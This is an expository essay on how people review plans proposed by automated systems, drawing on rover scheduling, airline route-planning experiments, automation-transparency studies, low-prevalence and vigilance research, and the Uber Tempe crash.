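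## Planning tools that recommend a plan for approval

Laser scanners can stop a forklift before it hits somebody, but a person has to judge an airliner's route around a storm, often after software has proposed one. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program take turns proposing, changing and checking a plan, and the results depend partly on which goes first.

### A rover's day, passed back and forth

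The team that ran the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity used a mixed-initiative program called MAPGEN to schedule each Martian day's activities, such as photographs, measurements and drives. The drivers used other tools to simulate the drives. The scientists requested more than a rover had the resources to do, so the team had to choose among the requests quickly.

MAPGEN combined an existing tool for editing activities and modelling resources with a planner that works with constraints, the rules a valid plan must obey (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, *MAPGEN*). It could also plan, schedule and reason about time automatically (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*).

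Planners of this kind can store a timing rule as limits on the gap between two events:

a ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ b

Suppose an instrument has to warm up for 30 to 45 minutes before a 20-minute measurement, and a 90-minute drive has to follow the measurement and end before a radio session at 15:00. Working backwards, the software can calculate that the drive must start by 13:30, the measurement by 13:10 and the heater by 12:40.

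Suppose a scientist wants the measurement at 12:30 instead of 11:00, to catch better light. The person editing the plan moves it, and the software reschedules the heater to start between 11:45 and 12:00 and the drive to start at 12:50 or later. If the scientist wants 13:20, no arrangement fits. The software can report the conflict, but a person has to decide whether to shorten the drive by ten minutes or give up the better light.

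Ari Jónsson, one of the developers, described a similar division of labour in SpaceNews. People could still make the key decisions, while the software enforced the rules and handled routine tasks. That seems sensible, because a person can easily overlook one timing rule among many, and the software can't judge whether a rock is worth photographing. But a plan can satisfy every constraint and still fail if the numbers in the rules are wrong, for example if the instrument needs 50 minutes to warm up on a cold morning and the rules allow less.

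Someone who builds a plan this way also sees the effect of each edit, and should know by the end why most activities are where they are. Users learn much less of this from a tool that presents a finished plan.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when the software goes first. They gave 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four cases in which storms threatened a flight that had just taken off. Every pilot had the same weather maps, with current conditions and a one-hour forecast, and could compare fuel and arrival times for up to four routes. The pilots differed in how they could produce a new route, with ten using each version of the tool:

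- **Sketch:** The pilot clicked on one waypoint after another, and the software filled in altitudes, speeds and fuel.
- **Ask:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and have the software find the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** The pilot could do all of this, but each case began with a suggested route already on the screen. The software had chosen it to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

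The instructions for the automatic version allowed pilots to accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

| Case | Choice | Sketch | Ask | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The software's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
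| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route, as the software suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The researchers selected the third case because the software handled it badly. Thunderstorms lay across a wide area, some rising to 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. When set to avoid all turbulence and rain, the software produced an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown together, but the software ignored that risk because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the software produced a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

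In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, which was four pilots compared with one. Neither publication reports a significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. All the pilots also saw the cases in the same order, and those with automatic suggestions had already received two sound ones, which may have encouraged them to accept the third.

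The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that automatic suggestions mislead pilots. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and the record of what they looked at and said is more informative.

### An uneven comparison

Most of the pilots who received automatic suggestions didn't accept them blindly, which is evidence against assuming that the four pilots trusted the software and stopped thinking. Nine of the ten explored routes in more than one direction in detail, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could ask for suggestions. The comparison slightly favors the automatic group, because they started with one route on the screen and apparently needed to produce only one more to be counted.

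Several of these pilots then made the same mistake. They produced a western route, opened the turbulence display, and saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They rejected the route for that reason, noticed no other plausible option, and took the eastern route by default. They showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route moved. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

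The turbulence display was bound to favour the eastern route, because the software had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence. The pilots rejected the western route because of its forecast turbulence, but didn't apply the test that the suggested eastern route would have failed. Turbulence wasn't necessarily a reason to reject the western route. A pilot using the ask version found moderate turbulence on his own western route, raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, and chose to go west.

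Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" and "overtrust" shallow labels. Most pilots in the automatic group did look at alternatives, but they needed to judge the tool's suggestion as critically as they judged the alternatives. A designer who accepted the labels might instead try to make pilots look at more alternatives.

Drawing a route by hand didn't guarantee good judgement. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route had picked it waypoint by waypoint and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

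The first case may show why a suggestion can keep people from thinking about the forecast. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms, but six of the ten sketchers stayed farther from it than the software's route did. The sketchers had to choose where to turn south, so they zoomed in on that part of the map, where they could see that the earliest turn passed close to the forecast storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Most pilots who received a complete route from the software checked it on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine.

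The software's route was reasonable in that case, so its users did nothing wrong. The researchers hadn't predicted the difference and admitted that they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

### What the suggestions saved

The second case gives the strongest support for suggested routes. Routes north and south of the storms were about equally long, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one a headwind. Going south took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one of the 20 pilots who had the software's help. Three sketchers never opened the wind map and so missed the headwind. The software's advantage may have been luck, since it searched for the shortest route rather than the one with the best winds, but the pilots it helped still saved fuel.

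Sketching also had drawbacks in the third case. Two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another flew east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route required.

In the fourth case, pilots reasonably disagreed about how to avoid an isolated storm drifting slowly north-east near Dallas. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, while the southern route gave more protection if the forecast was wrong. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route. An experiment that scored the software's answer as correct would have counted their cautious choice as a mistake.

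An airline can't easily weigh these results against each other. Saving a few per cent of the fuel on many flights is worth a lot of money, but a single flight between two merging storms could injure people. The balance depends on how often the software makes a bad suggestion and whether anyone notices. Four cases that researchers chose for their difficulty can't show how often that would happen in service.

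### Dispatchers and later airline tools

Airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, have more practice at choosing routes than most pilots. Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 dispatchers who used the same three designs. They concluded that a recommendation that comes early in a person's own evaluation can affect both how the person assesses the situation and how they compare solutions. A poor recommendation caused by the software's limitations could strongly influence people to make a poor decision.

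An expert's judgement is less independent if the software's answer has already shaped it. This weakens the usual defence of imperfect planning software, that an expert makes the final decision. A tool that criticises a person's own plan avoids giving them an answer before they have made that plan.

A later NASA project tried to make recommendations easier to question. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues had four dispatchers and two pilots monitor about 40 simulated aircraft. When bad weather, a system failure or a medical emergency forced an aircraft to divert, software helped them choose an airport. One version of the ground station showed the reasoning behind a recommendation and let users change how much each factor counted. It also replaced the software's numerical scores with verbal categories, because pilots had found the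 numbers misleading.

Participants preferred this version, and their average confidence that they had chosen an appropriate airport rose from 6.3 to 7.8. One said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision "without knowing why". But the researchers did not report the quality of the choices, so the extra confidence may not have been justified. The version also included other new features, such as electronic checklists, which may explain some of its appeal.

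Aerospace America describes a commercial program, Flyways, that often proposes routes dispatchers might not have considered. When a dispatcher rejects a route, the program prompts for a reason, such as the weather. It learns from both acceptances and rejections, so dispatchers can correct it over time. However, accepting a route may be quicker than rejecting it and giving a reason. If dispatchers accept poor routes without checking them, the program could learn to propose more like them.

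### Showing how the software chose a vehicle

Military researchers have studied explanations for recommended plans in more detail, mostly with software that assigns uninhabited vehicles to missions. They call a system more transparent if it reveals more about its reasoning. A common scheme has three levels. The first covers the system's goals and proposed actions, the second adds the reasons for them, and the third adds the predicted outcomes, sometimes with their uncertainty. A plan preview without an explanation shows only the first level.

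In an early experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants defended a simulated military base with land, air and sea vehicles. Software proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best one. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose more accurately when the software showed more of its reasoning, and they didn't need more time or find the work harder.

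Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) had people guide a convoy while software recommended changes to its route, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to accept bad recommendations when the software gave reasons for them, but became more likely to accept them again when it gave still more information.

Accuracy in these studies combines correct acceptance of sound plans with correct rejection of faulty ones, and only correct rejection measures whether a review catches errors. (Many of these papers use "hit rate" for correct acceptance, so a higher hit rate in their results doesn't mean that people caught more faults.)

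Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has measured the two separately in a series of experiments. Participants choose between two vehicles for each mission, and software recommends one. A map shows each vehicle's travel time, fuel consumption and risk of discovery, along with hazards such as rain that change those figures. In the more transparent version, bar charts show how the software calculated each score, with a symbol for every hazard it included. A hazard that the software overlooked appears on the map but not on the chart.

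Participants therefore have all the information they need to catch the error, whereas a driver looking at a path line has no record of what the software took into account.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people on 120 missions each. People who saw more detailed charts decided faster and more accurately than those who saw simpler ones, but they were no better at rejecting faulty plans. With the extra detail, people rejected good advice less often when the software was reliable only 65% of the time, but they still accepted bad advice when it was reliable 90% of the time.

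*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar pattern among 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with software that was right 75% of the time. More transparency led to faster decisions, lower workload, higher trust and more correct acceptances. It had no significant effect on correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the software overall.

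An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy without helping them catch faulty plans. Suppose 25 of 100 recommended plans are faulty, and people reject 70% of the faulty ones with or without an explanation. If the explanation raises their acceptance of sound plans from 85% to 92%, total accuracy rises from 81% to 87%, but they still approve seven or eight faulty plans.

The gain in correct acceptance is still useful, because someone who rejects a good plan may send a worse vehicle. But this gain gives an organisation little reason to expect that explanations will help people reject more faulty plans.

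Other experiments have found different effects on rejection. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which greater transparency made people reject fewer faulty recommendations. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm, in which trust based on transparency increased correct rejections, while trust based on reliability made people depend more on the swarm's software. The tasks and displays differed, so transparency may well help people catch errors in some systems but not in others.

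### Giving people a reason to check

Loft's group has also tried letting people choose when to see an explanation, on the theory that they would then study it more carefully. In two experiments reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose the detailed display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

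In these experiments, the detailed display made decisions faster but didn't improve accuracy, even when everyone had to see it. When the researchers combined the results with their earlier studies, they still found an overall benefit for accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. That is reasonable evidence that such displays help people use advice, but people could become more accurate overall just by accepting more good plans, without getting better at rejecting bad ones.

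Raising the cost of a mistake had a clearer effect on rejection. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which errors on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus. On those missions, participants checked the software's advice more and rejected more of its wrong recommendations. They could pay a small penalty to check the advice with a calculator, and did so less often when the software was more transparent. An explanation may therefore replace some of the checking it is meant to support.

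In the 2024 experiment, participants who saw the software's confidence ratings did no better overall than those who didn't. The ratings showed whether the software was "highly" confident (90% sure) or "somewhat" confident (60% sure). When it was less confident, those participants rejected more faulty recommendations but also more good ones, and became no better at telling the two apart.

The same paper contrasts this with a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots who saw changing confidence levels were less likely to follow bad advice about ice on their aircraft. When confidence was low in that study, the advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite. A confidence display is much less useful if the software is right more than half the time even when it is unsure, and it doesn't help with errors the software makes with high confidence.

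Reviews of the wider literature generally find that transparency improves the use of automation without adding to workload or decision time, but not all of that literature concerns approving plans. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 systematic review, only six studies (35%) had people respond to the software's proposals. The tasks in these studies included choosing vehicles to defend a base, finding violations of the rules for a drone mission, and accepting or refusing advice on how to keep aircraft apart.

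Many participants in the vehicle experiments were students with little training. Those in the 2024 experiment had a 20-minute presentation, 20 practice missions and short briefings on the displays. Professionals would know more about the task, so they might benefit more from an explanation, but they would probably see far fewer faulty plans.

### Plans from language-model agents

An agent based on a language model can also write a plan for a user to approve before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using such an agent for everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent could work well when its plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily misled people about how much to trust the agent. A list of sensible steps can look complete even if one is missing,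 and a user who doesn't know what the task requires may not notice the gap before approving it.

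## Why reviewers miss rare errors in plans that are usually right

In the vehicle-choice experiments, the software gave bad advice on at least one mission in ten. Faults may be far rarer in real use. Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 plans, of which 10 are faulty. If they catch 80% of the faulty plans and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, they reject 8 faulty plans and about 500 sound ones, so only about one rejection in 63 is correct.

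Those 500 stops make cars wait and passengers complain, and managers ask why so many good plans need a second look. Suppose the reviewers respond by objecting less, until their false alarm rate is 0.5%. If they can still tell good plans from bad as well as before, their hit rate falls to about 46%, so more than half the faulty plans go ahead.

### Where the 46% comes from

The calculation uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from the headset experiment. The standard model represents how wrong each plan looks to the reviewer as a number. For both sound and faulty plans, these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 for sound plans and d′ for faulty ones. The reviewer rejects every plan whose number is above a cut-off.

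If 5% of sound plans are above the cut-off, it must be at 1.645. If 80% of faulty plans are above it too, their average must be 0.842 higher, so

d′ = 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487

To stop only 0.5% of sound plans, the reviewer has to raise the cut-off to 2.576. That is 0.089 standard deviations above the average faulty plan, so the reviewer stops only 46% of faulty plans, the share of a bell curve above that point.

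This result assumes that impressions of faulty plans and sound plans are equally spread. If the impressions of faulty plans were spread a quarter more widely, the hit rate would fall to 54% instead of 46%.

By most ordinary measures, the reviewers have improved. They stop 50 sound plans instead of 500, and their share of correct decisions rises from 95.0% to 99.4%. (Approving everything would score 99.9%.)

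The higher cut-off may even be the right one, depending on what mistakes cost. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a reviewer should reject a plan when

L · (10 / 9,990) · K > 1

L is how many times more likely a faulty plan is than a sound one to give that impression, and K is the harm of passing a faulty plan divided by the harm of stopping a sound one. The lower cut-off (L = 2.7) is best if K is about 370, and the higher one (L = 27) is best if K is about 36. If a faulty plan could injure someone and a false alarm delays a taxi by half a minute, K is surely well above 370. A manager who presses reviewers to object less is therefore making a safety decision, perhaps without realising it.

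### Rare faults raise the cut-off

Reviewers may become reluctant to object even if nobody pressures them. In the experiment that started research on the problem, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe found the same pattern with traffic hazards in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022). Sixteen drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. When hazards fell from 50% of clips to 4%, misses rose from 18.2% to 39.7% and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity didn't change significantly. The equal-width model predicts a hit rate of 53% after such a fall in false alarms, but the drivers'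 hit rate was 60%, so the model may slightly underestimate hit rates.

In another experiment, 32 drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained a hazard, and 56.9% when only 1% did. Half of the drivers had read a warning about this effect and an instruction to look for the rare hazards, but this made no significant difference. The 56.9% figure is rough because each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session.

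Drivers miss even very dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined their results with other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. In the quarter of hazard clips rated most dangerous, drivers missed at least twice as many hazards when hazards were rare.

A serious objection to applying these results to plan review is that drivers in the experiments above learned after every clip whether they had answered correctly. When Kosovicheva's team removed that feedback, drivers missed 26.6% of hazards when hazards were rare and 23.6% when they were common, a difference that was not significant. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from visual-search studies. Rarity reliably raised the cut-off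 but did not consistently affect sensitivity, and immediate feedback made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for workplaces where feedback is slow or absent. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

Plan reviewers get feedback, but probably more on false alarms than on misses. A reviewer who stops a sound plan may hear about it within minutes because a car is late, but one who passes a faulty plan may never find out if a cyclist happened to brake. This imbalance should raise their cut-off for stopping a plan. Kosovicheva's team found that feedback on misses alone reduced the effect, but didn't test feedback on false alarms alone.

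### Attention fades during a drive

A reviewer with a higher cut-off can still tell good plans from bad, but long monitoring can weaken that ability. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), 22 people watched for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Their detection rate dropped steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also found the task demanding and stressful, which counts against the idea that they had simply stopped trying. Greenlee told the Texas radio station KTTZ that he had doubted drivers could act as a fail-safe, because earlier research had shown that people are bad at paying attention for long periods and at detecting rare, unpredictable events.

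The same researchers later tested 60 drivers on a similar task. The simulated car travelled through fog at 97 km/h and passed a vehicle waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Most of the decline in detection came after the first ten minutes. False alarms also fell, so the decline was partly due to drivers raising their cut-off for responding, perhaps because hazards had been more common during practice. But their sensitivity declined too. If fatigue lowered the plan reviewers' d′ from 2.49 to 2.0 while their false alarm rate stayed at 0.5%, they would catch only 28% of faulty plans.

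The task was much more intense than ordinary driving, because each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second and drivers had to judge 15 or 30 of them a minute. On a quiet motorway, attention may fade more slowly, or boredom may make it fade faster. In an on-road study of four partially automated cars, published in 2023, reaction times changed over the course of a drive, but how they changed depended on the car and on whether the automation was on.

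Drivers also change their habits over weeks of use. *Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 people for a month after they first used Tesla's Autopilot. They learned to answer the car's attention reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. According to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, an account by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, some drivers stayed distracted and made quick moves to stop the alerts. Counting only answered reminders would have made these drivers seem to be growing more attentive.

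In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people used Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups had become worse since the first two weeks, while the third had been highly distracted from the start.

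These studies measured attention rather than missed faults, and they tested older systems than Tesla sells now. In *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*, Cannon (2026) reported that AMCI Testing's evaluators, after testing Full Self-Driving for 1,000 miles, thought its smooth driving lulls people into missing sudden errors. This is an expert impression rather than a measured miss rate, but it fits the earlier findings.

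### Watching the obstacle and trusting the car

Drivers can pay attention and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a track, in a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes without traffic problems, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about three seconds ahead.

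For 76 of the drivers, the car was set not to react to the obstacle. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit it, even though they were looking at it. The car had reminded all 76 to watch the road whenever they looked away. Sixty had attended a training session of about half an hour that included a video of the system failing to detect an obstacle, and 16 of them still crashed. Reminders to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashed.

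Most of the drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, or had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so the crash may have influenced them. They also knew that they were on a test track with a test leader in the car, and some thought hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't be dangerous, so the crash rate on a real road could well be lower.

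A plan preview should help more with this problem than with fading attention. A path line running straight through the bag would show a watching driver that the car isn't going to steer around it, as the pointers did in Toyota's simulator.

The design of the controls can also affect drivers' willingness to act. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers accustomed to systems that share the steering. For the first group, even a small correction switches off the automation, so they have a reason to wait and see.

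### Hurry and shared responsibility

Time pressure made the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment more likely to miss conflicts. In the 60-driver experiment, people who had to judge a vehicle every two seconds detected fewer hazards and had lower sensitivity than those who had four seconds, yet the two groups rated their workload about the same. Reviewers with a growing queue may therefore not notice that their judgement is getting worse, which weakens any policy that relies on them to say when they need a break.

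A second reviewer may not catch the errors that the first one misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection of rare targets didn't improve when two people searched together. Each may have relied on the other, or both may have found the same targets hard to see. If two reviewers each catch 46% of faulty plans and their misses are unrelated, between them they will catch 71%, with about twice as many false alarms. The 71% depends on separate judgements, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the plan is unlikely to judge it independently.

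People also share responsibility with the machine, often without knowing which part is theirs. One driver in Victor's study who hit the bag said they "did not know that I should act on my own". In Austin, the remote assistant only answered a question, so no person reviewed the decision to pass the school bus.

### Why test results look better than service

Most of the preview experiments used frequent faults. Half the motions in the headset experiment led to a collision, and participants' sensitivity (d′) was 1.79. If they had to keep false alarms to 1%, as a busy factory might well require, that sensitivity would give a hit rate of only about 30%.

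People also respond faster to faults when faults are frequent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* compares two experiments in which a warning sounded as a hazard appeared. Drivers took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond when every clip contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in that extra time. The two experiments differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

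Researchers use so many faults because rare ones take too long to test. If one plan in 1,000 were faulty, a participant would have to review 10,000 plans to see ten faulty ones, which would take 42 hours at 15 seconds each. Even then, a participant who caught 8 of the 10 could have a true hit rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Laboratory conditions can also make people look worse than they are. A third of a second is a very short glimpse, and a wrong key press in an online study harms nobody. Professional reviewers also have more training, although Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifts the cut-off. A hit rate from a test with frequent faults probably overstates the hit rate in service, but finding out by how much requires measuring it on the job.

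### What an approval rate can't show

If a company's reviewers approve 99.9% of plans, the reviewers may be careless or the software may be very good. The table compares five kinds of reviewer on the same 10,000 plans.

| Reviewer | Plans approved | Faulty plans caught, of 10 | Sound plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% hit rate, 5% false alarms | 94.9% | 8 | 500 |
| Rejects 5% at random | 95.0% | 0.5 | 500 |
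| 46% hit rate, 0.5% false alarms | 99.5% | 4.6 | 50 |
| Makes no mistakes | 99.9% | 10 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When plans are usually right, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has almost the same approval rate as one who approves every plan without looking. A quota for rejections would make matters worse, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting plans at random.

To tell routine approval from justified approval, a company needs to find out afterwards which plans were faulty and whether reviewers rejected those more often than sound ones. Rechecking a random sample of approvals is slow because so few are faulty. If the reviewers with the 46% hit rate approved 9,945 plans, about five of them faulty, a sample of 500 would contain on average about 0.25 faulty plans. Starting with approvals that led to hard braking, a takeover or a complaint is more efficient, but it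 misses faults that did no visible harm. Planting known faults among the real plans gives a more direct measure.

The company also needs a copy of the plan, the images and any warnings as the reviewer saw them at the moment of approval. If nothing on the screen could have revealed the fault, even a careful reviewer would have approved the plan.

Records of the reviewer's actions can help, but they are easy to misread. An experienced reviewer may need only two seconds to approve a simple stop, but approving a turn across traffic that quickly is much more suspicious, especially if the reviewer never opened the camera view of the oncoming lane. A useful test is whether reviewers spend longer and look at more information on difficult plans than on easy ones. Even passing this test can't establish good judgement, since most of the pilots who accepted the poor eastern route had examined alternatives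 first.

To show whether the reviewer had a real chance to refuse, the log should also record how long they had, how many other requests were waiting, and whether the plan went ahead because they approved it or because time ran out. Under management by exception, a system that records silence as approval will show a high approval rate even if nobody was there to review the plans.

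## Errors that a preview cannot show because the system's model lacks them

Even a tireless reviewer can't reject a plan for a fault that the preview doesn't show. If a driverless truck in a freight yard fails to detect a pallet in its lane, the screen shows the planned path running down the middle of an open lane, just as it would if the pallet weren't there.

### Same beliefs, same preview

The software makes a preview from its world model and the plan based on that model. If two different situations produce the same world model, they also produce the same preview, so a viewer cannot distinguish them using the preview alone.

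Information theory has an exact form of this argument, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the true state of the world, B the system's beliefs and P the preview. The software produces P from B without looking at the world again, which makes a chain, W → B → P. For any such chain,

I(W; P) ≤ I(W; B)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The preview contains at most as much information about the world as the system's beliefs, and usually less. Adding smoother animation or a written caption can't raise this limit if the software generates them from the same beliefs.

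A preview can still reveal a lot about the system, because P is evidence about B. To find an error in B, the viewer has to compare it with something learned elsewhere. If V is the viewer's own view of the scene, the information it adds about the world is

I(W; V | B)

which means what V reveals about W to someone who already knows B. If the viewer sees only a picture that the software drew from B, this quantity is zero.

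### A pallet in the lane

Suppose a pallet lies in the truck's lane on one trip in 1,000, and the sensors miss 2% of pallets. In a million trips, the truck meets 1,000 pallets and misses 20. If it never detects a pallet that isn't there, its world model contains a clear lane on 999,020 trips. When the model says the lane is clear, the chance of a pallet is therefore

20 / 999,020 ≈ 1 in 50,000

A reviewer who then looks at the preview also sees a clear lane. The chance is still 1 in 50,000, because the preview looks clear on all 999,020 of those trips. Treating the preview as a separate check with its own 2% miss rate would give a chance of about 1 in 2.5 million, which is 50 times too low.

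A reviewer who could also see the lane through a window might spot 95% of pallets and wrongly report one on one clear trip in 10,000. Of the 20 pallets that the truck missed, this reviewer would report 19, and would make about 100 false reports on the other trips. About 16% of the reports (19 of 119) would be correct. Most of the stops would be unnecessary, but a 16% chance of hitting a pallet easily justifies a short delay.

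A path drawn over the real scene can expose an object missing from the system's world model. For example, if the model lacks a pallet, the graphics will not show it, but the viewer can see the real pallet and the path running through it. Participants in the Australian experiment similarly recognised a "shared intended pathway" that led to a collision the car had failed to predict. If the software had drawn the same path on its own map, which lacked the other road user, they could not have seen the conflict.

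### How separate the viewer's view is

The 95% in this example must hold for the pallets that the truck misses, which may be unusually hard to see. Both the sensors and the reviewer could miss a dark pallet in a badly lit lane. If the reviewer sees only 5 of the 20 pallets that the truck misses, about 5% of the reviewer's sightings are correct, and both the truck and the reviewer miss the other 15 pallets.

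Of the viewers discussed here, a driver looking through the windscreen has the view most independent of the system. Darkness and fog can still affect both the driver's eyes and the car's cameras.

A remote assistant sees only the car's images but can interpret them independently, and so may recognise a school bus that the software has mistaken for a lorry.

Rover planners can notice a rock in the photographs even if the software left it out of the terrain mesh. Pictures from orbit add a new view of the ground, unlike a second planner with the same photographs, because they come from a different camera at a different angle.

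Raw video may contain details that the software ignored. A reconstruction of the scene contains only what the software recorded, so designers who replace the video with a reconstruction to reduce clutter may remove the reviewer's only evidence of the scene that is independent of the software's model.

### Four kinds of error

A preview is most useful when the world model is correct and the planner makes a bad choice. If the display shows the planned path passing 30 centimetres from a cyclist, the viewer can see the problem and object.

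When the model omits or misclassifies an object, such as a van door recorded as part of a wall, the viewer needs another way to see it.

The model can also contain the right objects but mispredict how the vehicle will move. On an icy bend, the displayed path may stay in the lane while the car slides out of the lane. A separate view helps less here, because ice and soft sand can look harmless, as the ripple at Purgatory did.

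Finally, the model may have a person in the right place but predict the wrong movement. The viewer then has to predict what that person will do better than the model did. The airline planning tool made a related error when it treated the storm forecast as certain.

A single crash can involve several of these errors, and some may be visible in a preview while others are not.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

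On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator at the wheel, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had represented her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
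|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary | Partly |
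| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also didn't treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

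Judging by these records, a line showing the planned path would have looked safe until about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software planned to steer right around the object. A fuller preview with detected objects would have shown what the path line left out: the system kept changing its label for something beside the car's lane. An experienced engineer might have found that suspicious, but the display still wouldn't have shown a person crossing.

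The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's movement. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator could have done this by watching the road, without a better preview.

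The crash also shows that a camera can reveal much less than a person at the scene would see. The woman appears in the forward-camera recordings only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the dash-camera video suggested. A remote viewer with only the recorded images would have had less than a second to notice her and start braking hard enough to stop, and transmission delay would have shortened that time further.

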